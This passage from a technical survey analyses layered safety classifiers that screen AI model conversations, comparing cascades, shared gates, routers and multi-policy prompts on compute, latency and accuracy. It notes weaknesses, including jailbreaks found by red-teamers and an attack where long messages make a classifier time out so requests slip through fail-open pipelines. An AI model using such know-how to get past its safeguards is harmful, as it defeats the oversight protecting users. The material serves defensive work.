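The 100-fold reduction in compute comes from an offline test on stored conversations, which compared the probe cascade with running the new classifier on everything. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the reduction implies that only about 1% of exchanges needed the second stage. On live traffic, the same comparison gives a factor of 18. This is the relevant figure for a company planning capacity, because it reflects real traffic and excludes the benefit of changing models.

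The probe cascade used less compute than the cascade of two language models but refused more live traffic, 0.050% compared with 0.036%. That is a difference of 140 exchanges in every million. The two rates may have been measured on different traffic, so part of the difference could be chance.

The claim that the probe cascade is also the most robust of the four rests on very few events. If it were as easy to defeat as the cascade of two language models, testers would have found an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and one or none almost half the time. It is safer to conclude that the large saving caused no visible loss of protection. In 1,736 hours of testing, testers found no single approach that worked on all eight questions. Paid testers had not found one against the cascade of two language models either, though experts outside the bounty programme later did, with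 considerable effort.

The example service could save compute in the same way, because the first classifier uses two-thirds of the compute in each of its cascades. If equally accurate probes replaced that classifier, twelve cascades would use about 0.6 units and fit within the limit. However, probes trained on short texts can fail on very long ones.

### Google's probe and language model

Kramár and colleagues built a similar pair to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, with a probe as the first stage and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second. On their weighted average of error rates, the probe alone scored 2.64% and Flash alone scored 2.04%. Accepting the probe's decision when its score was very high or very low, and sending the remaining prompts (about 8%) to Flash, gave a lower error than either model alone.

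They also say that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That can't be the setting that defers 8% of prompts, which costs about a twelfth as much as sending Flash everything. A fiftieth corresponds to deferring 2%. Most likely, deferring 2% is enough to match Flash and deferring 8% gives the lowest error, although an appendix to the paper gives 3% as the share deferred at the best setting.

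The cascade's saving in compute is much more certain than its gain in accuracy, for which the evidence is weak. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also drew the compute curve by varying the thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best point look better than it is. They consider this harmless because they varied only one parameter.

Deferring more prompts to Flash reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that, the error rose because Flash's verdicts were replacing those of a probe that was more often right. On harmless security questions, for example, Flash wrongly flagged 14% and the probe 6.7%. Cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as the second stage did worse than those with Flash at every level of cost.

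### When a cascade does worse than one of its stages

Mayoral-Vilches reports several cases in which adding a stage made the result worse. The cybersecurity model's quick pass gives a probability. The cascade generates a written reply only when that probability is in an uncertain middle range, and the reply then decides the case.

| Task | Quick pass | Written reply | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising that a response is a refusal | 96.5% | 76.7% | 82.3% |
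| Judging findings from security tests | 83.3% | 95.8% | 87.5% |
| Reviewing agent records for risk | 73.7% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Reviewing code for vulnerabilities | 84.1% | 88.8% | 90.2% |
| Extracting facts about vulnerabilities | 43.4% | 38.0% | 48.3% |

The figures are accuracy for the first two tasks, accuracy averaged over the two classes for the next two, and the share of records with every field correct for the last.

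The cascade failed most clearly at recognising refusals. The quick pass was nearly always right, and the cascade sent its doubtful cases to the written reply, which was much less accurate. For findings from security tests, the written reply was more accurate than the quick pass, but the cascade never used it to check the quick pass's confident mistakes. The percentages fit a test of 72 findings, so the 8.3-point loss there is only about six findings. The two-point loss on agent records is well within the margin of error.

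The cascade did better than either of its two methods alone on code review and fact extraction. In those tasks, the two methods performed similarly well and tended to fail on different cases. Mayoral-Vilches concludes that a cascade improves quality under these conditions. If one method is better than the other, the cascade's quality usually falls between theirs, and the only reason to use it is cost.

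It can even fall outside that range. On 510 requests, some harmful and some harmless, the written reply caught 96.3% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless ones. The cascade did worse on both counts, catching 93.0% and wrongly flagging 15.2%. The thresholds probably explain part of this. The cascade sent requests scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 for a written reply and flagged any others scoring above 0.2. Requests scoring between 0.2 and 0.3 were therefore flagged without review, while more suspicious ones got a review that could clear them.

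A cascade that escalates only flagged exchanges leaves less room for such errors, because a bad second stage can do harm only by clearing violations that the first stage caught. To check for this, a company can label a sample of escalated exchanges and compare the two classifiers on that sample. Accuracy on all traffic is a poor substitute, because the second classifier may be more accurate overall but worse on the exchanges that reach it.

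## Avoiding a separate model call for every policy

Twelve separate cascades would exceed the example service's compute limit, mainly because twelve lightweight classifiers would all read the same text, even though 99.76% of exchanges violate none of the policies. Reading each exchange once, and checking further only when that reading finds a possible violation, takes far less compute. However, a model asked about twelve policies at once may judge each of them less well than a model devoted to one.

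### Four layouts and what they cost

The simplest pipeline makes a separate model call for each policy. If each call uses $c$ units of compute, checking $K$ policies uses $Kc$ units, which is 12 for the compute-intensive classifiers.

A shared encoder reads the exchange once, and a small output layer then gives a score for each policy:

$$C = c_E + K h$$

Here $c_E$ is the compute needed to read the input, and $h$ is the compute needed for one output. Since $h$ is tiny, adding a thirteenth policy takes almost no extra compute. The total would be slightly more than 0.1 units with an encoder the size of the smaller classifier, and slightly more than 1 with one the size of the larger classifier.

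A language model can instead take all the policies in one prompt and return a verdict on each. Let the exchange have $x$ tokens, each policy $p$ and each verdict $v$, and let reading cost $\alpha$ per token and writing $\beta$. Then

$$C = \alpha (x + Kp) + \beta K v$$

Twelve separate calls would use $K(\alpha(x+p) + \beta v)$ of compute, so the single prompt saves only the eleven repeated readings of the exchange. If an exchange is about as long as a policy and each verdict is one word, compute falls from 12 units to about 6.5, where a unit is the compute for one separate call. Prompt caching saves much more because the server stores its computations for the fixed policy text. The model then only has to read the exchange, which takes about half a unit. Twelve separate calls with cached policies would still take about 6 units.

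*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's moderation policy and 26,000 in Meta's. Policy length had little effect on speed when the researchers used their own hardware, where an open model with 31 billion parameters handled 61 posts a minute with a 242-word list of labels and 49 with the full Bluesky policy. Commercial models charge by the token, so longer instructions raised the cost of running GPT-5.6 on 4,000 posts from $17 to $63. Trimming the policy to save money still looks unwise, because the detailed rules roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%.

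The fourth layout puts a shared gate in front. The gate is one cheap classifier that estimates whether an exchange might violate any policy at all, and the policy classifiers run only on what it flags. If the gate costs $g$ and flags a share $e$ of traffic, each flagged exchange sets off $K$ further runs, and

$$C = g + e K c$$

Suppose the example service has a gate that uses 0.1 units of compute, catches 97% of violations and flags 6% of traffic. The total is 0.1 + 0.06 × 12, or 0.82 units, which is under the limit of 1. The gate could flag up to 7.5% of traffic without exceeding that limit.

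A router estimates which policy is at stake and calls only that policy's classifier. Its average compute per exchange is $g + \sum_k e_k c$, where $e_k$ is the share of traffic it sends to classifier $k$. If each classifier receives 0.5% of traffic, that comes to 0.16 units. The gate and the router both pass on about 6% of traffic, but the router runs one classifier on each of those exchanges, while the gate runs twelve. However, the router catches only 93% of violations, because it sends some to the wrong classifier.

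The table assumes independent errors and leaves the expensive classifiers at their usual thresholds.

| Layout | Units per exchange | Violations missed a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive classifier for every policy | 12 | 120 |
| Separate cascades for six policies | 0.9 | 1,283 |
| Shared gate, then all twelve classifiers | 0.82 | 188 |
| Router, then one classifier | 0.16 | 280 |

Both shared layouts are far better than cascades for half the policies. A compromise between them is to send each flagged exchange to the three policies that the router scores highest. That would use about 0.28 units and should recover many of the misrouted violations.

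### Pooled blood tests and coarse-to-fine search

Robert Dorfman worked out much the same economy in 1943, for screening American recruits for syphilis. A laboratory mixes blood from $k$ people and tests the mixture. A negative result clears everyone, and after a positive one the laboratory tests each person separately. If a share $p$ of people are infected and the test is perfect, the number of tests per person is

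$$\frac{1}{k} + 1 - (1-p)^k$$

At an infection rate of 1%, the best pool has eleven people and cuts the number of tests by about 80%. Dividing the gate's compute by $K$ gives an expression of the same form, $g/K + ec$, with twelve policies in place of the people in a pool.

The gate differs from Dorfman's pools, which test positive because someone in them is infected. About 96% of the gate's flags are false alarms, so nearly all the compute used after the gate goes to exchanges that violate no policy. A perfect gate would flag only the 0.24% of exchanges that violate a policy, and the total would drop from 0.82 to 0.13 units.

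Dorfman's calculation also shows that a pool can be too large, and this does carry over. Suppose the service divides its policies among $G$ gates, each costing $g$, and the same 6% of flags divides evenly among them. The cost becomes

$$C = G g + \frac{e K c}{G}$$

which is lowest when $G = \sqrt{eKc/g}$, about 2.7 here. Three gates with four policies each would cost 0.54 units. If one encoder can produce all the group scores in a single pass, extra groups cost nothing and there is no reason to stop at three. Twelve groups of one policy each bring back the router and its 0.16 units.

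Pooled laboratory tests can also miss an infection when healthy samples dilute the infected one. Similarly, a gate trained on twelve policies can be weak on one of them, and its average across policies may hide the weakness. If it caught every violation of eleven policies and 64% of those under the twelfth, it would still average 97%. The company therefore needs the gate's miss rate for each policy.

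In 2005, Gilles Blanchard and Donald Geman studied a more general problem, motivated by computer vision. A program has to check a patch of an image for many possible objects, and almost every patch is background. It can use broad tests that cover many objects or narrow ones that cover few. Each test uses some compute and has a power, which is the share of background it rules out. Under mild conditions, the best strategies start broad and become narrower, and the ratio of compute to power largely determines whether a broad test is worth running first. The gate does very well by this measure. It clears about 94% of harmless exchanges using 0.1 units of compute, or 0.106 units for each one cleared, whereas twelve classifiers at 0.1 units each use 1.2 units before they clear anything. However, Blanchard and Geman assume that no test ever rules out an object that is present, so their theory explains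 the saving in compute but doesn't account for the 3% of violations that the gate misses.

### One pass over all the labels

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) uses a shared encoder with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input is a list of possible labels, each preceded by a special marker, followed by the text to classify. The encoder processes the labels and text together, so the internal vector at each marker depends on both the label and the text. A small network then converts each vector into a score. In one pass, the model estimates whether the prompt and the response are safe, which of 14 categories of harm are present, and which of 11 jailbreak strategies (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards) the user has tried.

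The model averaged an F1 score of 87.7 on five collections of prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best of six competing models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. On four collections of responses, it scored 82.7, and the best competing model scored 84.1. It classified a short text in 26 milliseconds, compared with 426 milliseconds for a guard model with eight billion parameters that generates its verdict as text.

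The small encoder appears to perform very well for the compute it uses, but the benchmarks score only the overall verdict of harmful or harmless. They don't test whether the model picked the right category, and its training labels for the categories came from the language model GPT-4.1. The results are therefore good evidence that a small encoder can serve as a gate, but much weaker evidence that it could serve as a router or make the final decision on each policy.

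Zaratiana and colleagues also tested several rules for the overall verdict. The system can use the prompt safety output alone, or it can call a prompt unsafe when any of several outputs is positive. The table gives F1 scores for prompts.

| Outputs that can make a prompt unsafe | OpenAI Moderation | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 73.0 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.0 |
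| Safety or harm category | 69.0 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.7 |
| Safety or jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.2 |
| Any of the three | 66.9 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.3 |

This applies the any-positive rule to outputs that share an encoder. Adding outputs improves results on SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, where most prompts are clearly harmful, but worsens them on the OpenAI collection, which has more borderline text. Live traffic is mostly harmless, so the safety output alone may well be the best choice for blocking. For a gate, it makes more sense to flag text when any of the three outputs is positive, because a false alarm only triggers more classifiers, while missed text gets no further checks. The researchers chose to flag text when either the safety or the harm-category output is positive. They selected this rule on the same benchmarks they used for their main results, so the 0.7-point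 gain is probably overstated. On responses, adding the category output did not change the average score.

When labels are part of the input, the encoder must process them again for every exchange. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, compared this design with one that encodes text and labels separately and stores the label vectors. The version with stored vectors handled 54 requests a second and the other handled 51, with nearly equal accuracy, so storing the vectors helped little at this number of labels. The difference in speed would presumably grow with hundreds of labels or long descriptions.

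Their models can also mark names and addresses in the same pass, which would help with a privacy policy. But they were much weaker on multilingual responses, where the stored-label version scored an F1 of 49.9, against 79.2 for the best large model. Since an exchange includes the response, a company should test an encoder on whole exchanges before relying on it to clear 94% of traffic.

### Many policies in one prompt

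In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave models several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the label for every policy was right. Its open models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, scored 46.3% and 43.6%. The general model GPT-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

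A score like this falls quickly as policies are added, even if the model's accuracy on each one stays the same. If the model gets each label right with probability $q$ and its errors are independent, the score for $K$ policies is $q^K$. A model that is right 95% of the time on each policy would score 77% with five policies and 54% with twelve. A score of 46.3% corresponds to 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or 94% with twelve. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. Errors on different policies probably tend to occur on the same confusing inputs, which would make the true accuracy per policy lower than these estimates.

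The test is also stricter than a blocking pipeline needs, because it counts a violation labelled under the wrong policy as a failure. But on a harmless exchange, the score measures exactly what matters, since a single mistaken flag would both fail the test and block the user. The example service's twelve compute-heavy classifiers would score 98.8% on harmless traffic. OpenAI's inputs were clearly much harder than ordinary chats.

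OpenAI reports no run with one policy at a time, so the 46.3% doesn't show whether the policies interfered with each other. *LPG* comes closer to testing this. It gave guard models the same policies in different orders and checked whether the verdicts stayed the same, as they should. DynaGuard-8B, a model trained specially to apply policies in its prompt, gave consistent verdicts only 87% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% when the order changed. Qwen3-4B, a general model, was consistent 80% of the time, or 89% when it reasoned first. GuardReasoner-3B was consistent 66% of the time, although its accuracy rose when the order changed.

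A second test had more worrying results. The researchers took exchanges that violated a policy and deleted only that policy from the list, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% with reasoning, while DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict only 36% of the time. DynaGuard-8B seems to have judged many exchanges by a general idea of harm rather than by the listed policies.

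*LPG* tries to correct this in training. The model never sees the same list of policies twice, and it has to give the number of the policy that an exchange violates. On a benchmark with about 14 policies per example, which included shuffled lists and deleted policies, it reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B, which has twice as many parameters. On the collection that Kang and colleagues assembled, it reached 96.9% against DynaGuard-8B's 81.7%, but it had trained on other examples from that collection. Small models therefore still make a lot of mistakes with lists about as long as the example service's, though larger ones may do better.

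### Choosing which policies to reason about

Reasoning helped in both of those tests, but writing out an argument about each of twelve policies takes a long time, and most of the policies are irrelevant to the exchange. *AdaGuard* therefore varies the amount of reasoning by policy. The model writes one short analysis of the input, then labels each policy as easy or hard to apply to it. It gives a verdict immediately for easy policies, but for hard ones it first explains what the policy covers and how the input compares.

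The model learned this in two stages. It first imitated examples in which three other models had judged the same input and policy, with disagreement among them treated as a sign of difficulty. It then went through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Whenever the model reasoned about a policy, the training system also had it answer without reasoning. Reasoning that corrected a wrong verdict earned 1.5 points, and reasoning that spoiled a right one lost 1.25. Unneeded reasoning about an easy policy earned 0.8 points, while correctly skipping it earned 1. When the researchers left out the comparison between answers with and without reasoning, the model soon reasoned about everything.

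The table shows the results for the version with four billion parameters. Tokens and delay are averages per example.

| When the model reasons | F1, all benchmarks | F1, policies new to the model | Tokens written | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 89.3 | 86.6 | 116 | 2.64 s |
| For every policy | 89.7 | 88.2 | 1,069 | 11.55 s |
| For policies it labels hard | 90.3 | 88.2 | 669 | 7.45 s |

On new policies, *AdaGuard*'s selective reasoning kept the full benefit of constant reasoning with 37% fewer tokens. But that benefit is only 1.6 points, and selective reasoning takes nearly three times as long as no reasoning. Reasoning also introduced errors: late in training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was applied to but made about 17% wrong. Gemma 4, a general model with 26 billion parameters, matched *AdaGuard*'s score of 90.3 in 3.91 seconds with short answers. *AdaGuard*'s main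 advantage over Gemma 4 is that it is smaller and needs less memory.

*AdaGuard*'s F1 of 88.2 measures how well it detects that an input violates at least one policy on its list. Its F1 was 80.1 when each policy was scored separately, after it had reasoned about 32% of the policies. The model is evidently better at detecting a violation, as a gate must, than at identifying the policy, as a router must. If models that use less compute have the same weakness, a router should send doubtful exchanges to several classifiers.

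### OpenAI's topic classifier and reasoning reviewer

OpenAI's monitor combines a topic router with a multi-policy prompt. In the version described for GPT-5.5, a fast classifier determines whether the conversation concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard decides which part of a detailed list of threats the response falls under, if any, and blocks the response if it is high-risk. OpenAI has used the same arrangement for biology and self-harm, with the small classifiers set to catch nearly everything on the topic.

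OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the current system, which covers both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risks. It now has two kinds of topic classifier, one that reads the text and one that reads the deployed model's internal activations, as a probe does. A flag from either sends the conversation to the reasoning model. This any-positive rule does the least harm at this stage because a false alarm only leads to a review. For higher-risk uses, a separate set of activation classifiers detects signs that the model is about to produce harmful content and pauses the response until a second check is done.

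This layout avoids the worst problem of the long prompt because the reasoning model receives only the rules for the relevant topic. When a question is about toxins, the model doesn't also have to process policies on fraud or harassment.

OpenAI reported that the monitor for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that carries out tasks on the web, caught 84% of one set of test cases. The Astra card includes an outside test of the model with its safeguards by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Both Astra figures include the model's own refusals, so they don't measure the monitor's contribution alone, and the requests were presumably harder than everyday biology questions.

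Averages of this kind are also a poor measure of how well safeguards resist determined attackers. The UK AI Security Institute needed six hours of expert work to find a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied for testing. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not confirm that the final version worked because of a configuration problem.

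### Adding or rewording a policy

If the example service adds a thirteenth policy, on gambling, each policy's equal share of the allowance for wrongful blocks shrinks from 0.025% to 0.023% in every layout, so the twelve existing thresholds should rise slightly. The other effects of adding a policy differ greatly between layouts.

With one classifier per policy, the company trains a new classifier to add a gambling policy, or retrains an existing one when its policy changes. This is slow but can't break the other classifiers.

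With a shared encoder, the engineers can train a new output and keep the encoder fixed. The old scores then stay the same, but the encoder may not have learned anything useful about gambling. If they retrain the encoder, every score shifts and they have to set all thirteen thresholds again. With an encoder that takes labels as input, adding a policy only means adding a few words, but GLiGuard's encoder processes all the labels together, so a new label can change the scores of the old ones. The stored-label-vector design from Minko and colleagues avoids this side effect because it encodes each label independently of the text.

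Policies are easiest to edit when they are in a prompt, which is useful because companies revise them. OpenAI, for example, often launches a model with strict policies and adjusts them later. But because verdicts depend so much on the order of the list, a company that inserts a gambling policy should rerun its tests for the other twelve, as well as check that the model follows the new text. Majumdar and colleagues found that Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, scored an F1 of only 0.14 on a random sample of Bluesky posts, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. Supplying the complete policy did not close the gap. A relaxed rule may fail to take effect for the same reason that DynaGuard-8B kept enforcing deleted rules.

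Adding a policy can also require changing the gate. If engineers add a gambling rule to the reasoning model's prompt but don't update the gate, the gate will keep clearing gambling requests, and the rule will apply only to the few that the gate flags for other reasons. Tests of the reasoning model alone would not reveal the problem. A topic classifier is less affected when a policy is reworded, because a stricter rule on toxins still concerns biology, but a policy on a new subject needs a new topic. The activation classifiers in OpenAI's monitor also need separate training and tuning for each deployed model, so a new model can require work on the gate even when no policy has changed.

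## Order, simultaneous running and delay

Twelve classifiers that each use one unit of compute take 12 units in total whether they run one after another or all at once, but the user waits much longer when they run in sequence. If each one answers in 80 milliseconds, the sequence takes 960 milliseconds. Running them simultaneously takes 80 milliseconds, provided the company has enough hardware to run them all. In general, a sequence takes the sum of its members' delays, while a simultaneous run takes as long as its slowest member.

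One possible advantage of running the classifiers in sequence is that the pipeline can skip the remaining ones after the first flag, because a single flag is enough to block under the any-positive rule.

### The best order when the first flag ends the search

The compute saved by stopping early depends on the order in which the classifiers run. Suppose classifier $i$ uses $c_i$ units of compute and flags a share $p_i$ of traffic, independently of the others. Running the classifiers from the lowest $c_i/p_i$ to the highest uses the least compute on average, because it puts the highest chance of stopping per unit of compute first. People have rediscovered this rule many times, according to *A General Framework for Approximating Min Sum Ordering Problems* (2020). *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews decades of work on this ordering problem and related ones in medical diagnosis,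 databases and network reliability.

The proof needs only two neighbouring classifiers, $i$ and $j$. Once the pipeline reaches the pair, the expected costs of the two possible orders are

$$i \text{ first: } c_i + (1-p_i)\,c_j \qquad\qquad j \text{ first: } c_j + (1-p_j)\,c_i$$

Running $i$ before $j$ uses less compute exactly when $p_i c_j > p_j c_i$, or equivalently $c_i/p_i < c_j/p_j$. Swapping the two changes nothing else, because the earlier classifiers have already run and the pipeline reaches the later ones with probability $(1-p_i)(1-p_j)$ either way. Swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore reduces compute, and repeated swaps sort the classifiers by increasing $c/p$. For example, a classifier that uses 0.1 units of compute and flags 1% of traffic (a ratio of 10) should run before one that uses 1 unit and flags 2% (a ratio of 50).

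Choosing the next classifier based on earlier results can't improve on this, because the search continues only while every earlier result is "no flag".

The simple ratio can give the wrong order if classifiers tend to flag the same exchanges, because a privacy classifier is less likely to flag something that a similar fraud classifier has just passed. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large set of tests. An approximate method keeps the expected compute to at most four times the minimum. For twelve classifiers, a program can find the exact best order, since it has to consider only the 4,096 sets of classifiers that might have run so far.

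### Why a good order saves almost nothing here

Each expensive classifier in the example service flags about 0.12% of traffic, counting correct flags and false alarms. If the pipeline stops at the first flag, the expected cost is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{11} (1-0.0012)^k \approx 11.92$$

That is 0.7% less than the full 12 units, and the wait can reach 960 milliseconds. A better order would hardly help, because about 98.6% of exchanges trigger no classifier and so need all twelve runs. Even a pipeline that always started with a classifier that would flag the exchange, if there was one, would use 11.84 units on average.

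Compromising by running the classifiers in batches doesn't help much either. Three batches of four would take 240 milliseconds and 11.94 units, so the user would wait three times as long as for a simultaneous run to save 0.06 units.

A flag from any policy classifier decides the outcome for the whole exchange, but a negative result settles only that classifier's policy. The shared gate works the other way, because its negative result ends the search for all twelve policies. For searches that end at the first negative, Ünlüyurt reverses the ordering rule and ranks tests by their compute divided by their chance of a negative result. This is essentially the ratio of compute to power in Blanchard and Geman's theory. The ratio is about 0.11 units for the gate, while an expensive classifier uses about 840 units for each exchange it stops. Clearing harmless traffic early therefore accounts for almost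 all the savings, and blocking violations early adds very little.

Stopping early saves little even on the exchanges that the gate flags. About one in 26 of these is a violation, so stopping early could cut the average number of classifier runs per exchange from twelve to about 11.5 at best, and so the twelve classifiers may as well run at the same time.

### Slow replies accumulate like false alarms

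A simultaneous run has to wait for its slowest member, and any computer system is occasionally slow. If each of twelve calls has a 1% chance of being late, independently of the others, the share of exchanges that wait for at least one late call is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} = 11.4\%$$

To bring that share down to 1%, each classifier could be late only about once in 1,200 calls. *The Tail at Scale*, an article on keeping large web services responsive, reports measurements from a Google service that spreads each request over many servers. A single random server finished within 10 milliseconds for 99% of requests, but it took up to 140 milliseconds for all the servers to finish for the same percentage of requests. Waiting for the slowest 5% of servers accounted for half of those 140 milliseconds.

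Late calls are probably not independent, because a very long exchange slows all twelve classifiers at once. Fewer than 11.4% of exchanges would therefore be late, but people who paste in long documents would wait almost every time.

The most reliable way to reduce late results is to make fewer calls. With the shared gate, 94% of exchanges need one call and 6% need thirteen, which lowers the share of late exchanges to about 1.7%. A shared encoder needs only one call per exchange.

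Another remedy is a hedged request, which sends a second copy of a call to another server if the first server has not responded after a short delay. In a Google benchmark that read 1,000 values from 100 servers, sending the copy after 10 milliseconds cut the delay of the slowest request in a thousand from 1,800 milliseconds to 74 and added only 2% to the number of requests. Hedging works when the delay comes from a busy server, but it doesn't help when the exchange is slow to process because it is long, since the copy takes just as long.

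Escalating a small share of exchanges adds little to the average delay but a lot to the delay of the slowest exchanges. Suppose the gate takes 20 milliseconds and the expensive classifiers take 80. The average wait is then about 25 milliseconds, but the 6% of exchanges that the gate flags wait 100. The slowest 1% of exchanges are therefore almost all escalated, so a limit on their delay mainly constrains the second stage.

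If even one of the twelve is a reasoning classifier, such as *AdaGuard*, which takes several seconds, the combined result has to wait for it. Two recent papers suggest that a company can often avoid this delay. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026), like *LPG*, replaces written reasoning with internal steps, which makes its classifier 12.9 times faster. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small Llama model on the same data with and without reasoning, and the average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. An encoder with 395 million parameters scored slightly higher than both and used roughly a hundredth of a reasoning model's compute.

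Na acknowledges that current benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to improve results. They also test general harm and refusals rather than a company's own written rules. Reasoning slightly improved *AdaGuard*'s results on new policies. A reasoning model still seems worth having for unfamiliar or recently changed policies, provided it runs only on the few exchanges where the delay is acceptable.

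### Cancellation, time limits and missing answers

Once one classifier flags an exchange, the pipeline can cancel the others. In Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the manual for a web gateway component, the first check to block a request cancels all those still running. The user gets the refusal sooner, but cancelling saves very little compute because so few exchanges are flagged. It also means that the pipeline records only the policy whose classifier flagged the exchange first. If the company answers suspected self-harm with a helpline and suspected fraud with a refusal, it should let both classifiers finish.

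A time limit stops one stalled classifier from holding up the whole pipeline, but it also turns slow verdicts into missing ones. If each classifier's limit is set at the 99th percentile of its response time, 1% of its verdicts will be missing. With twelve classifiers whose delays are independent, 11.4% of exchanges will lack at least one verdict. The company has to decide whether to allow or block those exchanges.

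Vendors have made opposite choices about what happens when a check does not work. In Traefik's component, an error in any one check stops the request. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, documentation from 2024 for its Azure OpenAI service, states that a request still completes, unfiltered, if the filter is down or too slow. The customer's application has to check the result for an error message showing that the filter did not run. *The Tail at Scale* recommends skipping late parts of a search engine, such as advertisements or spelling correction, but skipping a weapons check is more serious.

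Suppose each expensive classifier fails to answer 0.1% of the time. If all twelve ran on all traffic and any failure stopped the exchange, the example service would block about 11,900 harmless exchanges a day, four times its allowance. Behind the shared gate, the cost is much lower:

| Exchanges that stop when a classifier fails | Harmless exchanges blocked a day | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|
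| Those awaiting either of two severe policies | 115 | 4% |
| Those awaiting any of the twelve policies | 690 | 23% |

Letting these exchanges pass would allow only about 0.2 more violations a day under each policy. Blocking them would cause more than 300 wrongful blocks for every violation stopped, which is a bad tradeoff for an ordinary policy.

The calculation assumes that failures are random, but an attacker may be able to cause them. Someone who discovers that a very long message makes the weapons classifier time out could get every request past a pipeline that lets exchanges through when a classifier returns no result. So the pipeline should stop the exchange when a classifier for either of the two severe policies fails, and let it pass when one for the other ten fails, perhaps after one retry. For those ten, the pipeline could also fall back on the low-compute classifier's score with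 a much stricter threshold.

### How Uber kept nine calls in ten under 100 milliseconds

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber runs on its customer-facing agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. One call checks the user's request before the agent starts, and another checks the response before the user sees it. The team required 90% of classifier calls to finish within 100 milliseconds.

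This requirement ruled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because sending each request to an outside server took too long. The team chose an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters for each token. The model writes a single token, allow or block, so it spends nearly all its time reading the input. About 93% of that input is instructions and policy text that stay the same on every call, so the server reuses its stored computations for them. The system also rejects inputs of more than 4,096 tokens before they reach the accelerator chip.

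On one accelerator, the 90th percentile delay stayed between 57 and 61 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second. The 99th percentile delay rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 milliseconds at 30 requests a second. These figures leave out network and application delays, and a user waits for two calls in each interaction.

The chosen model was faster than Qwen3-VL-30B but missed more hostile requests. In the selection tests, Qwen3-VL-30B had a median delay of 150 milliseconds and approved 7% of a set of general hostile requests. The chosen model took 95 milliseconds and approved 15%, although it also approved slightly more legitimate requests. The fastest candidate, with three billion parameters, took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, too few to be usable.

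The length limit also rejects 2.1% of production traffic. Pal and colleagues report that the system wrongly blocks less than 1% of legitimate traffic, but that figure apparently excludes these rejections. In the example service, rejecting 2.1% of harmless exchanges would be seven times the whole allowance for wrongful blocks. A company whose users send long documents would have to split the documents or use a slower check.

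### Choosing a threshold under a delay limit

Chen (2026), in *COGNIT-Guard*, writes the delay limit into the choice of threshold. The system is a cascade that screens prompts. A statistical classifier on an ordinary processor decides when its confidence is at least $\theta$, and otherwise a model with 322 million parameters decides on an AI accelerator. The threshold solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{error} + \gamma \cdot \text{false alarm}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[T(\theta)] \le T_{\max}$$

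Here $T(\theta)$ is the delay for one prompt, and $\gamma$ is an extra penalty for flagging a harmless prompt. Raising $\theta$ escalates more prompts, which generally reduces errors until the average delay reaches the limit.

Chen chose $\theta = 0.70$ on validation data and timed the system on 130 live prompts. The first stage decided 123 of them in 38.9 milliseconds on average. The other seven averaged 89.5 milliseconds: 38.9 for the first stage, 28.8 for handing the prompt over and 21.8 for the second model. The overall average was 41.6 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile was 76.3.

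The gap between those two figures shows the weakness of limiting average delay. Chen gives 50 milliseconds as a typical limit for such a system. At these speeds, the service could escalate 22% of prompts and still average 50 milliseconds, although every escalated prompt would take nearly 90. No threshold could meet a 50-millisecond limit on the 95th percentile, because the first stage alone takes 54.8 milliseconds at that percentile. A company that cares about its slowest responses should limit a percentile of $T$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[T]$.

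The breakdown also suggests ways to reduce delay. Nearly a third of the delay for escalated prompts comes from passing data between programs. Starting both stages at the same moment would cut that delay from 89 milliseconds to about 51. The pipeline would cancel the second stage whenever the first was confident, which is about 95% of the time, on average about halfway through the second model's computation. Cancellation saves meaningful compute here because it happens when the first stage clears a prompt, rather than when it flags one.

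The timings are rough because only seven prompts were escalated. Nearly two-thirds of the 130 prompts were violations, so ordinary traffic might escalate at a different rate. The live timings are still more accurate than timings on stored data would have been, since a test with precomputed features at the same threshold averaged 11.5 milliseconds, little more than a quarter of the live figure.

### Checking before, during or after the response

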